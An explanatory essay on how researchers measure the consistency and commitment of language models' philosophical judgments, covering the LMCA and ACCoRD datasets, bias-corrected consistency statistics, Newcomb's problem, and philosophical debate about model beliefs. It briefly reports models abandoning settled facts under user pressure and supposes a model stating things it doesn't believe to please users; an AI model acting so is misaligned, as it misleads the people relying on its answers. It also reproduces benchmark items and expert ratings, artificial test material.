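People who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. It introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of short texts that each defend a position, with one or more critiques of each text. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on how central the point it attacks is to the position, how successfully it attacks that point, whether its own claims are correct, and how good it is overall. A model then rates the same critiques, and researchers can judge how good its ratings are even though nobody knows whether the position is true.

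One of the texts contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports a moral belief, which one can do without making a moral claim. A better critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, apparently without distinguishing between reporting an "ought" and asserting one.

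The researchers score a model on every pair of critiques of the same position. If the model ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, its error is zero. Otherwise, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model swaps only the last two. Its error on that pair is 0.3, and its average over the three pairs is 0.1. The researchers then average across positions. Because only the order of the model's ratings matters, a model that rates everything between 0.1 and 0.2 can still get a perfect score.

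The dataset has some weaknesses as a standard of good judgment. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely it agrees with her. Cooper and colleagues also warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, while those by models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the style of a critique without following its reasoning. LMCA has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, LMCA's creators estimate that the best possible judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the expert ratings, because the experts' ratings also vary.

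### Measuring consistency without counting chance

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist and one of LMCA's creators, used the dataset to test whether models that judge arguments consistently also judge them well. He had models reword critiques slightly, approved 398 of the rewrites by hand, and had many models rate the originals and the rewrites. A good judge should give both versions the same rating on average. Since a model's ratings vary from run to run, he collected 20 to 40 ratings for each version.

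Let X be the rating that a model gives the original on a single run and Y the rating it gives the rewrite, and let μ<sub>X</sub> and μ<sub>Y</sub> be their averages over infinitely many runs. We want to estimate (μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>)². If we replace μ<sub>X</sub> and μ<sub>Y</sub> with x̄ and ȳ, the averages of n runs each, the estimate (x̄ − ȳ)² is too large on average. Even if the model treats both versions identically, x̄ and ȳ will differ a little by chance, and squaring makes every difference positive.

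The size of the excess follows from a general rule: the average of a squared random quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of x̄ − ȳ is μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the variance of x̄ − ȳ is (Var X + Var Y)/n. Therefore

E[(x̄ − ȳ)²] = (μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>)² + (Var X + Var Y)/n

and subtracting the last term gives an estimate that is right on average:

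D = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n

The variances are also unknown, but a researcher can estimate them without bias from two or more runs of each version.

In an invented example, a model gives a critique an average rating of 0.62 and its rewrite 0.54. Each version is run 20 times, and its ratings have a variance of 0.04. The squared difference is 0.08² = 0.0064, and the correction is (0.04 + 0.04)/20 = 0.004, so D = 0.0024. Chance alone would produce, on average, more than half of the apparent inconsistency. If the averages had been 0.60 and 0.56, D would have been 0.0016 − 0.004 = −0.0024. A true squared difference can't be negative, but researchers have to keep negative estimates because replacing them with zero would make the average across all the pairs too large again.

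A model could be perfectly consistent on this measure by giving every critique 0.5, but its ratings would be useless. Oesterheld therefore divides by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. If that variance is 0.05 in the example, the final value is 0.0024/0.05 = 0.048. A model can't improve this value by moving all its ratings proportionally closer to 0.5. Halving their distance from 0.5, for instance, would divide both D and the dataset variance by four. A model could still get a good result by mostly answering 0 or 1, since that produces a large variance and such extreme ratings may also be easy to repeat.

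### Are consistent judges better judges?

Oesterheld first compared 32 models from several companies, all with the same prompt. The correlation between inconsistency and error in ranking critiques was 0.38, so the less consistent models tended to be worse judges. If there were no real relation, a correlation at least that strong would occur about 3% of the time. He had left out one small Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. Including it reduced the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance, though a correlation based only on the models' ranks barely changed (from 0.36 to 0.35). Some models were also clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that was among the most consistent.

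More capable models tend to be better at most things, so this comparison can't show that consistency is related to judging arguments in particular. Oesterheld's second experiment avoids the problem by testing a single model, GPT-5 Nano, with 116 settings. Each setting combined a random temperature with a prompt assembled at random from expert-written instructions and rated examples. The correlation was 0.24, or 0.28 by rank. Temperature doesn't seem to explain the correlation, since it wasn't significantly related to either quantity.

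A correlation of 0.24 means inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error (0.24² ≈ 0.06). If both measures follow a bell curve, the most consistent of the 116 settings should be about 0.6 standard deviations better than average at ranking critiques, which is useful but far from the best available. The true correlation may be stronger, because Oesterheld could measure each setting only roughly, and random error usually weakens a correlation.

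Dividing by the dataset variance could also have created some of the correlation. A judge that clearly separates good critiques from bad ones will probably spread its ratings widely. The wide spread lowers its measured inconsistency, even if its ratings of original and reworded critiques differ as much as another judge's do.

With Claude Haiku 3, an older model, the correlation across 105 settings was only 0.03, or 0.13 by rank. The data were incomplete, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more because Anthropic had retired the model. This weak result doesn't clearly contradict the GPT-5 Nano result. With samples of this size, plausible values are about −0.17 to 0.22 for Haiku 3 and 0.06 to 0.40 for GPT-5 Nano, so both models could have a true correlation of 0.15.

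### Questions linked by logic

The answer to one question can also constrain the answer to another. Oesterheld's example involves Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take only a closed box, where a predictor may have put a million dollars, or take both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. Philosophers call taking only the closed box one-boxing.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory favours one-boxing. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both yields an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

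If evidential decision theory implies one-boxing, then one-boxing is right whenever the theory is right, so a model should be at least as confident in one-boxing as in the theory. It can be much more confident in one-boxing, because there may be other reasons to favour it. For example, a model can consistently be 30% confident in the theory and 80% confident in one-boxing, but not 70% confident in the theory and 50% confident in one-boxing.

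The model might defend the second pair by doubting the implication, so a researcher should also ask how confident it is in the implication. Suppose it is 70% confident in the theory and 90% confident that the theory implies one-boxing. The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most 30% + 10% = 40%. The chance that both are true is therefore at least 60%, so the model should be at least 60% confident in one-boxing.

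*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Dutch book argument, which treats degrees of confidence as prices for bets, to explain what is wrong with violating such constraints. Suppose the model that gives evidential decision theory 70% and one-boxing 50% pays 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the theory is correct, and sells for 50 cents a bet that pays a dollar if one-boxing is correct. It has spent 20 cents more than it received. If the theory is correct, so is one-boxing, and the two payouts cancel. If the theory is wrong, the model receives nothing and may have to pay out a dollar. It loses at least 20 cents either way, even if the two questions were asked in separate conversations. Nobody could settle such bets, but the guaranteed loss shows that the two probabilities are inconsistent.

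Other constraints fix a value exactly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests models against the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

If a model is 50% confident in evidential decision theory, certain of one-boxing if the theory is true and 40% confident of one-boxing if it is false, its overall confidence in one-boxing should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a check that needs no probabilities. A model tries to write something that meets a criterion, and a second call to the same model judges whether it does. One could apply this to arguments by asking a model for a decisive objection to causal decision theory and then asking, in a new conversation, whether that objection is decisive.

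Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) have since built a larger test of this kind, ACCoRD, which they describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. It has nearly 14,000 model-generated constraints of 18 types. For example, a model should never be more confident that two claims are both true than that the first one is true. Each question goes to a separate instance of the model, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The researchers checked 567 of these constraints by hand and use only those in their overall index. As of August 2026, even the highest-scoring models were well short of perfect consistency.

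The team also separates understanding decision theory from taking a side. Their DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers about problems like Newcomb's, and another 130 about which choices a model favours. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first set right, and Epoch AI notes that random guessing would get 40%. A model could answer all 407 correctly and still favour either theory, just as two experts can agree on what both theories recommend and disagree about which to follow. In an earlier paper from 2024, Oesterheld and his coauthors found that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to favour one-boxing. The correlation doesn't show whether understanding the arguments leads models to that view or whether better models have also learned more from the writers who defend it.

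Kimi K2.6 gave inconsistent answers to two logically related questions in an informal experiment from 2026. The experimenters had trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In these games, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating with a copy, because the copy will probably make the same choice, while causal decision theory favours defecting. After the training, Kimi called cooperation with a copy irrational in 18 of 20 runs. Users of the online forum LessWrong generally recommend cooperating in this situation. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour there, Kimi never answered yes in 20 runs, and it tended to conclude in its reasoning that cooperating was rational after all.

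### What training for consistency could do

Companies can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics, but not on whether insects are conscious, because nobody knows the correct answer. Oesterheld hopes that they could reward consistency instead. People who disagree about insects can agree that two paraphrases of a question deserve the same answer, and models can produce many paraphrases. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) similarly proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. The hope is that a model would find it hard to keep hundreds of related answers compatible without thinking the issues through.

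Research on questions with known answers gives this some support. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks and found that answers were more likely to be correct if they changed less under neutral rewording. But a model can be accurate without being consistent. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across the reformulations of only 60.3% of them. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models sometimes violated logical constraints more often than smaller ones, but warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse.

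Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because incompatible views can each be consistent. One model could accept evidential decision theory, always recommend one-boxing, and cooperate with its copies. Another could accept causal decision theory, take both boxes, and defect. Both would pass every test described above, but at least one would be wrong. A consistency constraint also doesn't determine which answer should change. A model that is 70% confident in evidential decision theory and 50% confident in one-boxing could become consistent by raising the second figure or lowering the first, and training might favour whichever change is easier to learn. In the experiment with Kimi, training only rewarded choices in a game and gave the model no new argument for causal decision theory, yet the model became 3.4 times as likely to call that theory correct.

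Models could also learn to be consistent in useless ways. A model that answers 50% to everything gives the same answer to paraphrases, and its answers for a claim and its negation add up to 100%. Some other constraints would rule this out, since three mutually exclusive theories can't all be 50% likely. A subtler risk is that a model learns to ignore small differences in wording even when they matter. It would then give the same answer to "Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?", which are different questions. Training would therefore need pairs of questions that should get different answers as well as pairs that should get the same one.

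The constraints can be mistaken. Most of those in ACCoRD have passed only an automated check, and a model trained on a false implication would learn to follow it. This is a particular danger in philosophy, where people often dispute what a theory implies. Some philosophers also doubt that the truth about ethics forms a tidy system. They think that values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no general principle settles every conflict. This view is logically consistent, but a model rewarded for making its answers fit together might find it easier to adopt one simple principle than to handle many competing considerations correctly.

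Oesterheld's correlations come from randomly chosen prompts, and they might not hold up under training that pushes hard for consistency alone. A direct test would be to train a model on consistency and then compare its ratings of new critiques with experts' ratings. If the model became more consistent but still treated a report of Aunt Dahlia's belief as a moral claim, the training would only have made it repeat that mistake more reliably.

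## Whether unstable answers mean there is no commitment

A model's answer can change for many reasons, and only some of them are evidence against it having a view. The conclusion we can draw from a change depends on what the researcher held fixed.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The whole prompt | Only the sampling | The model has no firm answer |
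| Rewording | The question and the criterion | Wording, labels or order | Framing affects the answer, if the meaning really is the same |
| Criterion change | The subject | The standard for choosing | Often nothing is wrong |
| Role or conversation | The question | The text before it | The model is playing a character, or its view is unstable |
| Counterargument | The question and the criterion | Reasons or pressure | Openness to reasons if only good arguments work, sycophancy if pressure works too |
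| Linked questions | The model | The question | Incompatible answers are inconsistent, unless a further view reconciles them |
| Conduct | The view the model has stated | Whether it has to state the view or use it | The stated view doesn't guide the model's choices |

### Five explanations of a changed answer

Suppose a model picks moral realism in 60% of runs and anti-realism in 40%. There are at least five possible explanations, and each predicts different results in further tests.

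The model may have no view. In that case, its answers would depend on chance and on features of the prompt that have nothing to do with morality, such as which option comes first. Once a researcher controls for those features, the model should favor neither side. The rates at which it affirms related claims should also be inconsistent. For example, it might affirm moral realism in 60% of runs but agree in only 20% that a whole society could be wrong about slavery, a claim realists generally accept.

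The model may instead be about 55% confident in realism. It would then have a view about how strong the case for realism is. If so, it should report a figure near 55% however the researcher asks for it, and its replies should acknowledge that the question is close. Small changes to the prompt should reverse its answer on realism but not on questions where it is more confident.

A model that plays several characters should change its answers in groups. One character might be a scientist who rejects both moral facts and free will, and another a humanist who accepts both. If the model switches from the humanist to the scientist, its answers on both questions should change together and stay that way for the rest of the conversation. If the model instead had near-even confidence about moral realism, a change in that answer would give no reason to expect its answer on free will to change at the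 same time. The worldview study found something like the group pattern after long conversations, when several answers changed together.

The model may also have a steady view that its training or the answer format hides. If so, that view should show up in tasks where the model hasn't been trained to hold back. A model that tells every user that philosophers disagree might still consistently give higher marks to essays that assume realism than to equally well-argued essays that reject it. Without such evidence, the claim that a model has a hidden view explains nothing, because one could make it about any evasive answer.

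Finally, the two answers may be reasonable replies to different questions, as they often are when the criterion changes. In that case, the answer should depend on what the question means. For example, every clear way of asking for the simplest theory should get the same answer. The model should also be able to state how the questions differ and use that difference to predict its answer to a third. The prediction matters because a model can easily make up a difference after it has answered.

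The explanation may vary from question to question. A model could be nearly undecided about realism, have no view on whether numbers exist and hide a firm view about abortion. In the core-beliefs study, models gave up settled facts under pressure. They are unlikely to have been nearly undecided about whether 2 + 2 = 4, so they were more likely playing an agreeable character.

### The dispute over belief

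Philosophers disagree about whether models literally believe anything, partly because the models' answers are unstable. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, describes positions from denial to realism. Some sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, fictionalists accept it only as a useful pretence, and realists think it can be literally true.

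Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions has reason to accept that it has beliefs. In their view, people reliably recognise when somebody answers a question, and they recognise it in ChatGPT too. Answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions. However, the same everyday practice makes us hesitate to credit a person with a view about morality if they call it objective on Monday and deny this on Tuesday for no reason. Even if the argument shows that models have some beliefs, it doesn't show that they have one about moral realism.

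In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models represent the world internally and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representation. In one example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A simple classifier could then read from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When other researchers altered those states, the model's next move fit the altered board. But Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that this model relied on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict. A model might likewise answer most ethical questions well without a single theory behind its answers.

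Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question about action open. Agents built on language models can plan and carry out long programming tasks, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, and each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies.

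One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Two agents that disagree about realism are then like two people who disagree. This allows for belief in each conversation, but the model as a whole would have no view on realism. The other reply is that the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes pursues it by stating things it doesn't believe. That could explain why answers follow a user's opinion, but not why they change when options A and B are swapped, since few users care about the order.

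Grace Helton's theory of belief raises another difficulty. It holds that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models still learn from the text in their prompts. If so, a user who argues a model out of realism has changed what it believes in that conversation, but the change does not carry over to conversations with other users.

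Chalmers proposes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that models have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes a claim if one can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that claim. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretivists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term. Researchers can therefore investigate what models quasi-believe before anyone settles whether models have real beliefs.

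One might object that this sets the bar too low. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the viable theories of this general kind attribute beliefs to agents built on language models, but that some versions might attribute them to thermometers too. This is less of a problem for Chalmers, since calling a thermometer a quasi-believer is a weak claim. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises a different worry about consciousness. Developers train models to reproduce human conversation, so imitation may explain behaviour that in an animal would be evidence of a mind. But people also pick up many views by imitation, so for commitment, the origin of a view matters less than what happens to it afterwards.

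Calling these states quasi-beliefs doesn't remove the problem of instability. If the order of the options decides whether a model affirms realism, we can't interpret it as believing either view, so it doesn't have a quasi-belief about realism. Chalmers ties the entity a user talks with to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the model. This has the same drawback as the separate-agents reply, because a company that deploys a model wants to know what the model will tell the next user.

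The role-play account, associated with Murray Shanahan, holds that a model plays characters and that any views it expresses belong to them. Shanahan had already warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "believes" can make these systems seem more human than they are. He and two colleagues later illustrated the role-play account with a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object before the game starts, but a model only has to give answers that fit some object. If the software reruns the final turn, the model may reveal a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Similarly, a model that has defended realism for ten messages may never have settled on it, and may only be continuing a conversation in which somebody defends realism.

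*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that the characters themselves may have minds. Using the example of two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, it argues that characters can emerge from an interaction and have a continuing psychology. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still think the role-play account leaves room for commitment, because the default character that post-training gives a model could be committed to realism whether or not anything behind that character believes in it.

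Belief may also not be all or nothing. Schwitzgebel (2000) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that in some in-between cases it isn't quite right to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. A model that affirms realism and defends it well, but ignores it when giving advice, might be such a case. If so, listing what the model does would be more informative than deciding whether it believes realism. Schwitzgebel's account of belief also includes dispositions to have certain experiences, which a model may lack altogether.

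Studies of models' internal states haven't settled the question yet. Millière and Buckner report that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like internal state: it must track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model writes. Current methods fall short of this standard. Classifiers trained to pick out true statements from a model's internal states did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Contested questions such as moral realism are harder still, because nobody can check whether an internal state tracks the truth about them.

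### Predicting answers from one degree of belief

If a model has a belief, knowing that belief should help an observer predict the model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this with nine models on three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and for each case they asked the models for a numerical probability, two ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

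They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about a case, and that the probability p of a "yes" decision rises with it:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β log(z/(1 − z)), where β > 0

Here α is the model's general tendency to answer yes, and β is how sharply its decision depends on z. If all the answers depend on the same value of z, an estimate of z from some of them should predict the rest.

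Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent forms, which makes framing effects visible. Suppose a model is 25% confident that a patient has kidney disease. If it is told to recommend a test whenever the probability is above 20%, it should recommend one. It should also accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. If the bet wins only two points, the model should refuse, because it would lose 0.25 points on average. That bet corresponds to a threshold of 33%, at which the model should not recommend the test.

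For the most capable models, the inferred number predicted the other answers well, ranking cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often required more confidence to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision. (Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion.) Such differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined for this.

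Asking a model directly for a probability also worked well. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that every usual measure of a model's confidence is unreliable. In Millière and Buckner's summary of their case, the confidence a model reports varies by chance, the share of runs that produce a given answer depends on settings such as temperature, and the probability of a word isn't the probability that a claim is true.

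The result is less directly relevant to philosophy than it may seem. The 500 cases differ in their evidence, and a model can rank a sick patient above a healthy one in every format while still changing its answers on close cases. A philosophical equivalent would need many contested claims, some much better supported than others, and decisions that depend on those claims.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to a conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between lines of reasoning, so a model's conclusion depends considerably on how it happens to reason that time. But answers from one line of reasoning still helped predict answers from another, which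 suggests that the answers share something from training.

Researchers could do the same with realism. They would have a model reason about it once, copy that reasoning into several new conversations and ask a different linked question in each, then repeat the process with new reasoning. If the answers are consistent when they follow the same reasoning but conflict when they follow different reasoning, the model forms a view as it reasons but doesn't bring a settled one to the conversation.

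### Professed values and choices

Commitment also requires acting on a view. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared professed values with choices in ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in 47 people in the United States. The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes security, tradition, benevolence and power. To measure professed values, they used a standard questionnaire in which respondents rated how closely they resembled the people in short descriptions. To measure choices, they took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write actions that expressed each value. Respondents then chose one action from four at a time.

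The values that models professed correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values their choices expressed. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. Each correlation is based on only ten pairs of numbers, so one or two outliers could account for the difference between models and people.

Huang and colleagues interpret the low correlations as a gap between knowing and acting. But the choices may reflect which options were good advice more than they reflect values. All ten models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. The human average also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99, even though individual people differed widely. If the cautious option is usually sensible for somebody in debt, respondents will often choose it whether or not they value security highly. A fairer test would offer options that are equally good advice. Recommending an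 action to a stranger is also quite different from carrying it out.

Huang and colleagues report a second gap, which has a simpler explanation. Four models picked the action that best matched a given value 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they picked it less often, which the researchers call resistance to role-play. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. But an ambitious person doesn't choose the most ambitious option in every situation, so the right answers under the two instructions can differ, and a small drop is reasonable.

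*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models have values because their answers vary around a stable centre. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 responses to the World Values Survey. The models' answers clustered together, away from those of the human populations.

A stable centre is weak evidence of commitment, because any fixed random process has one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the share of heads will stay close to 60% over many long runs of tosses, but the coin has no view about heads. The researchers also report that about half of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country, but this compares one model's repeated answers with differences between people. A single person who answered the survey many times would probably also vary less than their country's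 population.

The tasks also differ greatly from philosophical questions. To show that subjective answers fluctuate, the researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 predict which emoji belonged with a tweet. Over half of the items got inconsistent answers across five runs. Several emojis may suit a tweet equally well, so this shows little about how a model would answer a question about free will. The surveys are closer to philosophy because they concern values, but someone who prizes independence over tradition could hold any view in metaethics.

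A test of philosophical commitment needs tasks where holding the view should change the answer. A model that denies free will should be reluctant to recommend punishment merely because an offender deserves it. A model that holds that personal identity depends on memory and character should take that into account when a patient with severe dementia seems to want something different from what they earlier put in writing. But rival theories often support the same act, and views about whether numbers exist may have no bearing on how to act. In these cases, researchers may have to rely on testing whether the model can correctly argue from the view to its consequences.

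### What developers ask for

Developers intend some of the reticence and variation. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions about them. Operators can change these defaults. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to divide its confidence among several views instead of adopting one fixed framework.

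OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, sets an objective point of view as the default. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones fairly and in proportion to their support. As of 2025, it made an exception for fundamental human rights violations, which the assistant should clearly call wrong. Both companies revise these documents, and a model may not follow them fully.

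If Claude followed its constitution, it would not hold a single moral theory. Its confidence would stay divided among several, such as 40% in one and 30% in each of two others, and a survey that forced it to choose one would hide this. A model could also decline to give its opinion on abortion in one product and argue one side in a debating app, following its instructions both times. But nothing in the constitution's aims would justify an answer that depends on which option comes first.

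### What present tests miss

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one judge models by their verdicts on cases, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference standard such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts. Only 28 check whether verdicts are consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Their search ended in July 2025, so the review doesn't include many of the more recent experiments on consistency.

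In nearly all the papers, the prompts already pick out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. This is a particular problem for testing commitment, because a person who cares about animals notices when a plan would harm them, even if nobody raises the subject. A test could ask a model to summarise the costs in a long set of business documents, where one line mentions how a supplier treats its animals, and check whether the summary includes that line. Only three of the papers test whether a model recognises that it needs more information before judging a case.

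About half of the papers ask models to justify their verdicts, but none tests whether the stated reasons produced those verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if it gives a reason that the model would also treat as binding in similar cases. A model that condemns a lie because it betrays a friend's trust should therefore object to other betrayals of trust, including ones that involve no lie.

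They also want more tests of steerability, meaning how well a model adjusts its moral outlook to the people it serves. Only 13 of the papers examine it. Steerability need not conflict with commitment. A lawyer can argue a client's case without changing her own mind, and she will still refuse to forge evidence. Likewise, a model's commitments may be easiest to find in what it still objects to under every reasonable set of instructions.
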